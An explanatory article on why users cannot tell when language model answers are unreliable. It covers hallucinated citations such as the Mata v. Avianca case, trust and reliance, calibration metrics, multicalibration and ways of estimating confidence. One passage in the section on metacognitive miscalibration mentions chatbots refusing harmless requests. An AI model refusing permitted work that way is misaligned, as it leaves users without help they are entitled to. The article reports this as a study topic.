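# Trust in AI outputs: why users cannot tell when a language model's answer becomes unreliable

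## Unreliable answers, trust and the three places where a warning can be lost

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. Much of what they write is correct, but some is false, and the false parts usually read just like the rest. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Those who study trust in AI outputs try to find out whether readers can recognize such statements and what would help them do so.

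In a well-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. An international treaty, the Montreal Convention, gives passengers two years to sue, and Mata filed in February 2022, so his lawyers had to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The precedents they cited came from ChatGPT. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how such a draft might read. The draft restates the plaintiff's name and the two-year limit. It correctly sets out the legal question of whether the limit is an ordinary deadline, which a court can pause, or a condition that the claim must meet to exist at all. It notes that a federal appeals court took the strict view of an older treaty. Then it cites *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case ChatGPT invented,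 as a 2019 decision holding that the limit can be paused.

The draft is a simulation, but ChatGPT did invent *Varghese*, and Mata's lawyers cited it to a federal court along with five other opinions that did not exist. The draft's wording does not change when *Varghese* appears, and the citation has a volume, page, court and year, as genuine ones do. Restrepo and colleagues argue that the good paragraphs beforehand make matters worse, because a lawyer who spot-checks the opening and finds it accurate will relax. They did not test this on readers.

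These errors have become rarer, though not always easier to see. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a study of poetry workshops. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth caught the error only because of having co-written the study, which never looked at memory. Illingworth reports that newer models have almost stopped inventing references, and that the usual fault is now the overclaim, in which the summary of a real source goes further than the source does. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raised the worry that people may stop checking once the answers are right often enough.

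### How a model produces an answer

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses everything in the conversation so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred rounds.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, that text has no labels marking statements as true or false, only examples of fluent language. Things that follow consistent patterns are easy to learn from such examples, including spelling, matching parentheses and, presumably, the format of a legal citation. But patterns in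 the language don't show whether a particular case exists. After a phrase that introduces legal support, a likely continuation is a case name, then a volume number, then a page, so the model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.

A second stage, post-training, turns this raw predictor into an assistant. Developers reward the kinds of answers that people or tests rate highly, which shapes tone and length as well as content. Post-training also removes some false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but argue that most tests still favour guessing because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. Many chatbots now also search the web, which adds real documents to the model's input before it writes.

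No step in this process marks a sentence as true. The probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next. They can track the truth, sometimes closely, but a model can also spread its probability over several wordings of one true fact or concentrate it on a single popular error.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language, and that they would arise in some form whatever order the words came in. They reject the explanation that generating one word at a time causes the errors, because human speakers also produce one word at a time.

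### Three senses of "unreliable"

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Calling the first answer unreliable could mean any of three things.

- The answer is false. Kalai's birthday is not 3 July, and anyone with the right record can establish that.
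- Answers of this kind are often false. This is a statement about a class of questions, here the birthdays of people who are not very famous. Kalai and colleagues give a rough floor for such classes: if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong.
- The answer was right by luck. A model that guesses a date has a 1-in-365 chance of being correct, as OpenAI notes. On the day the guess lands, the answer is true and the process behind it is no better than before.

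A model that names capital cities correctly 99 times in 100 is still wrong once, and users cannot tell from its record which answer is wrong. Published error rates have the same limit because they describe a whole class of questions. If the model guesses and happens to be right, a careful user who looks the answer up will trust that guess more. Asking the same question again, or several similar ones, is more likely to expose the problem.

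Long answers are harder to classify, because a legal brief with a dozen sound sentences and one invented case is neither true nor false as a whole. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore label each name, date and citation in a response separately. The responses they labelled mix supported and fabricated details, sometimes within a single passage of legal text.

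### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The terms for the reader's side of the problem, trust and reliance, come from older work on autopilots, ships and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed that work and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They defined reliance as a behaviour. Applied to language models, trust is willingness to accept an answer without checking it, and reliance is using the answer. In Lee and See's account, beliefs lead to attitudes, then to intentions, then to behaviour. Workload, time pressure and a person's confidence in their own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

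Trust and reliance can therefore each occur without the other. As an example of trust without reliance, Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. For the reverse, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, of whom 187 used language models. One user reported "Little trust, especially with important topics", and 31% of users said that hallucinations had significantly reduced their trust. These people still used language models, though the survey cannot show what they did with any particular answer.

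A system's trustworthiness is how capable it is at the task in hand, and people can trust it too much or too little. Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have done the job. The first case resembles what worries people about chatbots, which is called overreliance. It means using a wrong answer when it was possible to check or refuse it, as Mata's lawyers did with *Varghese*, which they could have looked up.

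Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance, which affects what a number appears to show. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne as finding that 66% of employees "rely on" the output of language models without verifying it, but elsewhere they write that the same 66% "trust" it. If the survey recorded what employees do, the figure does not show whether they skipped verification because they were confident, hurried or indifferent.

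Chat logs have the same limitation. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a classifier to sort 368,644 real user replies to checkable claims or recommendations from chatbots. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on. Some presumably believed the chatbot, but others may have looked the answer up elsewhere or doubted it without saying so. Biswas and Lin state that their labels record visible acts, not private trust.

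Lee and See call trust temporally specific when it follows moment-to-moment changes in what a system can do, rather than its long-run average. A reader of the Mata draft would have needed trust that held for several paragraphs, dropped for one sentence and perhaps recovered afterwards. The adjustments people describe are much coarser. About 11% of the participants in the Ryser survey said they deliberately vary their trust with the situation. One put it at 100% when an error would not matter and at 70-80% when the answer had to be correct. Adjusting trust to the stakes is sensible, but it does not help a reader find the unreliable sentence.

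### The explainability gap

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, claim in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) that trust in AI suffers because "there is no science that predicts – or that can explain to the public" when a response will turn wrong, misleading, irrelevant or dangerous partway through. They offer a formula for when this happens, and they tested a later version on small models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026).

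The opening claim combines two complaints, one about predicting failures and one about explaining them, and either could be true without the other. A formula might predict failures but mean nothing to anyone outside the field. A plain explanation, such as "it tends to guess about obscure people", might be true and easy to understand without identifying any wrong answers in advance.

The claim is also somewhat too strong as a description of the science. Kalai and colleagues can say a good deal about which kinds of facts a model will get wrong, and Obeso and colleagues can flag many invented names as the model writes them. But researchers can still rarely tell in advance when a model is about to fail, and they have few ways to get any of this information to the person reading the answer.

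In the Ryser survey, 49% of users said hallucinations had not changed their trust, so trust may not have suffered as much as Johnson and Huo suppose. The problem for these users may instead be that their trust does not fall when the answers get worse.

"Explainability gap" is a working label here for the difference between what can be known about when a model's answers fail and what a non-expert can be told, understand and use. A warning can be lost at three places. The system may have no usable signal that an answer is bad, the signal may exist without anyone conveying it, or it may reach people who do not understand it or do not act on it. Each later section tests one of these possibilities. The distinction matters because a better detector does not help a reader who never sees its output.

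A label or percentage on the screen can help only if something measurable differs between a real citation and an invented one, and there is fairly good evidence that something does. Obeso and colleagues trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, their best detector reached 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This means roughly that, given one invented and one genuine detail at random, it scores the invented one higher nine times in ten. The labels marking which details were invented are imperfect. Another model produced them by searching the web, and a human checker agreed with it on 84% of 50 sampled items. The detector also looks only for fabricated names, dates and citations, and an answer can be wrong in other ways.

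An ordinary chatbot user cannot see those activations and may not see even the evidence that is easier to obtain. Anyone shown the three birthdays DeepSeek gave would doubt all of them, but a person who asks once sees only one date, stated plainly. An answer can also imply support that the reader cannot check. In the chats that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers invoked research, reports, experts or other outside authorities, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The exported logs may omit some sources that users saw, so the true difference could be smaller.

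A warning can fail even when it reaches the user. In the Ryser survey, 82% of users already knew that language models hallucinate, yet 14% could not say whether it had happened to them. Mata's lawyers received a much more specific warning when opposing counsel and then the court questioned their citations, but they responded with affidavits vouching that the cases were real.

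## Calibration and discrimination: two different things a confidence score can get right

The detector that Obeso and colleagues built gives each name and citation a number, and any warning about a particular answer needs a similar number. A confidence score estimates the probability that a particular answer is correct. It can come from the model's probabilities, from agreement among repeated answers or from asking the model how sure it is. Researchers test these scores for calibration and discrimination, and a score can pass either test perfectly while failing the other completely. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the answers turn out to be right, and discrimination is whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

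### Calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual definition. A system is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence *p*, a share *p* are correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A system's confidence scores are calibrated if, for every score it uses, the share of answers that are right matches the score. Of all the answers marked 80%, for example, about 80 in 100 should be right. Calibration describes groups of answers, so it doesn't identify which 80 are right.

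Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct, and three systems score them.

- System A gives every answer 70%.
- System B gives 90% to 60 answers, of which 54 are correct, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are correct.
- System C divides the answers exactly as B does, but gives them 99% and 90%.

A is calibrated, since 70% of its answers are right. So is B, because 54 out of 60 is 90% and 16 out of 40 is 40%. C is badly overconfident, especially about the 40 weaker answers. Anyone can achieve calibration the way A does. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy has a calibration error of exactly zero.

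Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, measure the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin *m*, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share correct and $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence. A and B both get 0. For C the sum is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.50, or about 0.25, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average.

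ECE can depend heavily on the width of the bins. If a system gave 72% to the 60 stronger answers and 67% to the 40 weaker ones, its ECE would be 0.22 with bins ten points wide. With bins twenty points wide, all 100 answers would fall between 60% and 80%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE would be 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify the width they choose.

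### Discrimination, and a score that mixes the two

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the 0.5-to-1 scale on which Obeso and colleagues' best detector reached 0.90. If $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen correct answer and $s^-$ that of a randomly chosen incorrect one, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

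*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, you bet that the correct one has the higher confidence score. AUROC is how often you would win, with a tie counting as half a win.

With System A every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. System B's 70 correct and 30 incorrect answers form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. In 1,296 of them the correct answer has 90% and the incorrect one 40%, and in another 708 the scores tie. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.79. System C also gets 0.79, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and C puts the answers in the same order as B.

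The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a confident error raises it far more than a hesitant one. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Brier score is the sum of a penalty for miscalibration and the variation in correctness that remains among answers with the same confidence score.

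| | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Miscalibration part | Remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| System B | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| System C | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A system that gave every answer 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. C does no better, even though it sorts the answers as well as B. Because the Brier score also reflects discrimination, a lower score doesn't always mean better calibration, as Detommaso and colleagues warn. If B had given 95% and 45%, its Brier score would be about 0.15, still well below the perfectly calibrated A's.

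### Which answers to check

Suppose someone has time to check 40 of the 100 answers. With System A, they have no reason to pick one answer over another, so they would find about 12 of the 30 errors. With System B, they would check the 40 answers marked 40% and find 24 errors, leaving 6 among the 60 answers they skipped.

With System C, users could do equally well if they saw all 100 scores side by side and checked the lower ones. But a chatbot user normally sees one answer at a time. An answer that System C marks 90% looks safe but is more likely to be wrong than right. Someone who checks only answers marked below 80% would check none of System C's answers. Of the three systems, only B has scores that help someone reading a single answer decide whether to check it.

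C's fault is easy to repair. Anyone with a record of its past answers can replace 99% with 90% and 90% with 40%, and the result is System B. Relabelling doesn't help with A, because A gives good and bad answers the same number.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, found a similar pattern when testing seven open models on multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Recalibrating each language separately cut the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. But a model could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English, and recalibration did not raise this share. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to about 51%. Much like System A's scores, the recalibrated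 scores were correct on average but gave little help in choosing which answers to trust.

It is less clear why the ranking is so poor. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared, because the models' confidence ranks hard English questions badly too. When Grimbly instead matched questions by their difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models still answered the African versions less accurately. The models' confidence may therefore be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in those languages, or the questions may simply be harder for the models in those languages. Either way, the confidence scores are a poor guide for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer in Wolof.

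Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC, which measures discrimination, less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibration. Yet they introduce calibration with two models that are each right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose errors are "flagged", which is discrimination. If such a model gave every answer 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated but flag no errors, as their own later example of a constant 70% score shows. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses AUROC, because models' stated confidence is so often on the wrong scale. Discrimination seems the better place to start, because developers can correct the scale afterwards with labelled answers but cannot recover an ordering that the scores never had. A reader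 who sees only a percentage still needs it to be both calibrated and discriminating.

Real confidence scores can also lack both calibration and discrimination. Matta and colleagues tried three ways of scoring one reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions. Two gave near-certain confidence whether or not the answer was right, and their AUROCs were only 0.56 and 0.60. The third, which measured agreement among 16 attempts, reached 0.83.

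### The reference-class problem

System B's calibration holds over all 100 answers together, which can hide errors on particular kinds of question. In an example from Detommaso and colleagues, a score could be too low for questions about US state capitals and too high for academic citations, yet perfectly calibrated over the two combined. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose half of B's answers are about capitals and half are citations.

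| | Marked 90% | Marked 40% |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 40 of 40 correct | 8 of 10 correct |
| Citations | 14 of 20 correct | 8 of 30 correct |
| Both together | 54 of 60 correct | 16 of 40 correct |

The bottom row is System B from earlier, with an overall ECE of 0. Its ECE within each topic is 0.16, but the errors run in opposite directions and cancel across topics. A researcher who asks only for citations will find that 6 of the 20 marked 90% are wrong, three times the rate the score implies, and could not learn this from a published figure for overall calibration.

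The underlying difficulty is called the reference-class problem. Any answer belongs to many classes at once. A citation for a theorem, requested in Swahili and marked 90%, belongs with other answers marked 90%, other citations, other answers in Swahili and other answers about advanced mathematics. The success rates of these classes may differ, and there may be no records for answers that belong to all four. The data don't determine which class's rate is the probability that this citation is genuine. Detommaso and colleagues note that there may not even be a probability between 0 and 1 to find, since a given answer is either right or wrong.

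Matta and colleagues argue from an extreme case that every imperfect confidence score is miscalibrated for some group. If you look only at the answers a model got wrong, any confidence above zero is too high. That group is of no practical use because nobody can pick it out beforehand. Miscalibration matters in groups that people can recognise before they know whether the answer is right.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages, across eight model families and more than 100 languages. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, may cause some of these differences. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that this training made models overconfident in languages with little training text, without making them more accurate.

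Other groups of inputs have no obvious name. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, which let them find regions of overconfidence and underconfidence without defining them in advance. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset they tested, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. These figures may not apply to chatbots, because the models were base models, which have had no post-training, and one of the four datasets concerned human preferences rather than facts. The results still suggest that a model's confidence scores can be badly calibrated on a large share of its inputs.

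### Calibration within groups

A partial remedy is to require calibration inside each group as well as overall. This is called multicalibration, and it asks that

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{group} = g) = p$$

for every score *p* and every group *g* on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, so one answer can count as both "mathematics" and "high-school level".

Developers need a set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. For each combination of group and score, they work out how wrong the score is and how many answers it affects. They correct the combination with the largest total error, then repeat until no large errors remain. In the example above, the first correction would raise the ten capitals scored at 40% to 80%. After four corrections, the capitals have scores of 100% and 80%, and the citations have scores of 70% and 27%.

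The Brier score falls from 0.15 to 0.12, and AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.89. Relabelling C's scores could not have raised AUROC. The corrections differ by topic, so they can change the order of answers from different topics. A citation that had 90% now ranks below a capital that had 40%. The order within each topic stays the same, which is why treating each language separately did not help the models in Grimbly's study.

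How much this helps depends on the groups. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) predicted hallucinations by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Calibrating by topic rather than only overall lowered the Brier score from 0.137 to 0.127 on one broad exam benchmark and from 0.148 to 0.114 on a set of factual questions.

But answers within a topic still differed in reliability. Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores were well calibrated. Fedorova and colleagues then divided these answers according to the reasoning the model had written out before answering. Only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. This comparison used fewer than 90 answers, so the exact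 figures are uncertain, but adding groups based on the written reasoning reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15.0% across four benchmarks.

Presumably someone could divide those groups again, but the data eventually run short. Narrower groups contain fewer marked answers, so the corrections start to fit chance patterns. The marked answers must also come from questions like those users will ask. Fedorova and colleagues found that each predictor worked best on the benchmark used to calibrate it, and they warn that one built for trivia could do badly on politics. Multicalibration can therefore make a score reliable for the classes that developers thought of and had data for, but it does not give the probability that one particular citation is real.

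### Confidence in one answer, uncertainty over all of them

Confidence and uncertainty are different things, although people often use the words as opposites. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines confidence for a question and one answer to it. Uncertainty is defined for the question alone, and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over all the possible answers.

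A model asked where a minor novelist was born might put 50% on Leeds and 50% on York, or 50% on Leeds and 1% on each of fifty other towns. If we take the probabilities at face value, confidence in Leeds is the same in both cases, but uncertainty is much greater in the second. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 1 bit for the two towns and 3.8 bits for the long list. With two candidates, a user can look up both, while with fifty-one, the sensible response may be to search from scratch or admit ignorance.

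A model can give a false answer with low uncertainty, and high uncertainty doesn't always mean that an answer is bad. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, which more data or a search could reduce, from uncertainty that comes from the question itself. "What book should I read next?" has many good answers, so spreading probability over them is not an error.

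If a model's confidence scores were real probabilities, the scores for all the competing answers to a question would add up to 100%. Matta and colleagues asked their reasoning model each question 16 times, collected the different answers and had the model state its confidence in each. The totals differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points on average. The model reported near certainty for several answers that could not all be true, so a reader shown only one of these scores would have learned very little from it.

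### A wider meaning for "miscalibration"

Hu and colleagues want to apply calibration to much more than confidence scores. They argue that many failures researchers study separately are forms of miscalibration, and they sort these failures into four overlapping types.

- Probabilistic miscalibration: the model's outputs do not follow a distribution that the prompt specifies. When people ask GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random number between 1 and 10, it may give 7 more than 60% of the time.
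- Semantic miscalibration: the model's confidence does not match the correctness of its claims. Confident hallucinations belong here, and this is calibration in the ordinary sense.
- Distributional miscalibration: the outputs cover too little of the range of valid responses, as when stories about a group of people keep repeating the same clichés.
- Metacognitive miscalibration: the model misjudges its own abilities, and so guesses, searches or refuses at the wrong times. One sign of this is a model that spends nearly 1,000 tokens on adding 2 and 3.

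The extension works well for random numbers because the prompt states the target, anyone can count the results, and calibration has always meant matching probabilities to frequencies. It also draws attention to the odd fact that a model can correctly report that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time and still fail to produce heads at that rate.

Loss of diversity is harder to describe as miscalibration. There is no right or wrong answer to check, so Hu and colleagues compare the outputs with a "reference distribution", which somebody has to choose. They mention that models disproportionately recommend historically Black colleges to users who reveal that they are Black. Calling this miscalibrated makes a value judgement sound like a measurement, because someone must first decide how often a good adviser would recommend those colleges, and counting outputs cannot settle that.

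The metacognitive type groups errors in an estimate with errors in the decision based on it, though either can occur without the other. A chatbot that refuses a harmless request may have overestimated the danger, or its developers may have trained it to refuse at a very low level of risk. Hu and colleagues accept a similar point about medical diagnosis, where a model might have low confidence but answer anyway because its training favours responsiveness. Better calibration would not change that model's decision to answer.

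The paper anticipates the objection that these four problems are unrelated. It replies that all four reflect a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty, and that separate fixes are only patches. This is hard to reconcile with its description of the framework as "diagnostic rather than causal". Its best evidence for a common source is that post-training tends to reduce both calibration and diversity, but one process can cause two different kinds of damage.

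The typology is a useful checklist for developers because it makes them specify which output they are testing and what it should match. But it stretches the term in a way that doesn't much help someone deciding whether to believe an answer, and it doesn't treat discrimination separately. Hu and colleagues themselves object to a model that is right 90% of the time and "equally confident in its correct and incorrect answers". If that confidence is 90%, the model meets their formal definition of perfect calibration, but its user still can't tell which answers to check.

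## How a confidence estimate is obtained from a model

Developers and researchers get a confidence score from a language model in five main ways. Some methods measure internal confidence, which is computed from the model's probabilities, repeated answers or activations. Others record expressed confidence, such as a percentage the model writes after its answer. The methods need different kinds of access to the model, which determines who can use them.

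| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write this answer, or to reply "Yes" when asked if it is correct | Probabilities of the output tokens | At most one short extra request |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model writes | Text only | A few more words |
| Agreement among samples | How often separate attempts give the same meaning | Text only, though some versions use probabilities | Several extra answers and the work of comparing them |
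| Classifiers on activations | Patterns inside the network that go with right or wrong answers | The model's internals | Marked answers and training, then very little |
| Trained confidence | An estimate that extra training has taught the model to give | The ability to retrain the model | Marked answers and training, then very little |

### Token probabilities

A model computes a probability for each token it writes, so the simplest score just multiplies them. If the first token of an answer had probability $q_1$, the second $q_2$ and so on up to the last, $q_T$, the score is

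$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Each of these probabilities takes account of the question and the tokens already written. This score is a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer: ten tokens at 95% each give 60%, and thirty give 21%. Averaging over the tokens deals with length, but the score still describes one particular wording. "Leeds", "In Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" divide the probability of a single fact among them.

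The problem is smaller when only a few answers are allowed, as in a multiple-choice test. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all permitted labels. If a model puts 45% on "B", 5% on each of "A", "C" and "D", and the rest on tokens that are not options, its confidence in B is 45/60, or 75%. Across seven tasks, this correction raised the average AUROC of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 0.54 to 0.75, but it made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B.

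For open questions, Xie and colleagues turn the problem into a choice between two labels.

1. The model answers the question, for example by naming Sinclair Lewis as the winner of the 1930 Nobel Prize for Literature.
2. The software asks the model whether that answer is correct and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No".
3. The software reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the reply.
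4. It divides the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two. If "Yes" has 60% and "No" has 15%, the confidence is 80%.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models at Anthropic propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They reported encouraging results on a range of tasks and found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were formatted properly. This was early evidence that a model's probabilities contain information about its errors.

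Xie and colleagues tested five open models on tasks that included trivia, school mathematics and sorting news articles. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.75 and 0.81, but the ECE was between 0.11 and 0.26 because the scores bunched near 0 and 1. This bunching made the scores hard to use. In one experiment, the software searched for documents whenever confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions that led to a search from 25% to 31%.

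### Asking for a number

A user can ask a chatbot to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The model writes this number token by token, like any other text, and the number need not match the probabilities behind the answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared stated confidence with confidence from token probabilities in four models. They showed each model a question, the options and its own earlier choice, and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with confidence from token probabilities, and separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

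In their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) report that stated confidence also tends to be too high. Some of the fixes they list have the model generate competing answers first, or prompt it to think again. Generating competing answers seems sensible, because the model Matta and colleagues tested reported near certainty for several answers that could not all be true. But each of these fixes takes more requests, which reduces the method's main advantage, that it adds almost no computation.

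### Agreement among samples

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, as one would expect if it were guessing. Sampling methods turn this kind of variation into a confidence score by asking the same question many times and measuring how much the answers differ. Answers can be worded differently and still agree, which makes the variation hard to measure.

Semantic entropy, the best-known solution, measures variation in meaning. It comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, who built on a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers. They sample ten answers to a question. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each one implies the other. The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups,

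$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group *k*. Suppose ten answers about a novelist's birthplace divide into four for Leeds, three for York, two for Hull and one for Bradford. Then

$$H = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1)$$
$$= 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 1.28$$

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If all ten answers mean Leeds, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. If the answers name ten different towns, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30. A method that compared wordings would also give 2.30 for ten differently phrased answers that all meant Leeds.

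Entropy measures the uncertainty for the whole question. The natural measure of confidence in one answer is the share of answers in its group, which is 40% for Leeds.

The version worked out here needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights each group by the probabilities of the answers in it, but this seems to add little. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.791 with the probabilities and 0.779 without them for Falcon-7B, an old model, answering trivia questions.

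The grouping step can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. Because the year doesn't imply the full date, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as suspect. Longer texts also take more computation to check. To check short biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers broke them into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. A biography with seven claims therefore needs at least 21 extra answers.

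Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on activations. The models tested are now old, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Asking the model worked better with larger models, so the ranking might be different today.

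Later tests suggest that semantic entropy is still strong but often not the best method. *Semantic Energy* (2025) replaces the probabilities with logits, the raw scores from which a model computes them. On one set of questions, this raised the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.716 to 0.761. It helps most when the samples barely differ, because semantic entropy gives a score of 0 to every question whose ten answers all match. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods. In the setting with the fewest sources of uncertainty, semantic entropy scored 0.807 on Llama-3.1-8B, well below the best method's 0.872. On Gemma-3-12B, it came first in two settings with more sources of uncertainty, but with AUROCs of only 0.734 and 0.707.

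Ten samples can also miss much of the variation. For the novelist in the previous section, a model puts 50% on Leeds and 1% on each of fifty other towns, so the true entropy is 2.65 nats. A typical set of ten answers would contain Leeds five times and five other towns once each, which gives an estimate of 1.50 nats. Liang and colleagues note that the text-only version generally underestimates entropy in this way. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a correction based on an estimate of how many meanings exist, and checks it against the entropy from 100 samples.

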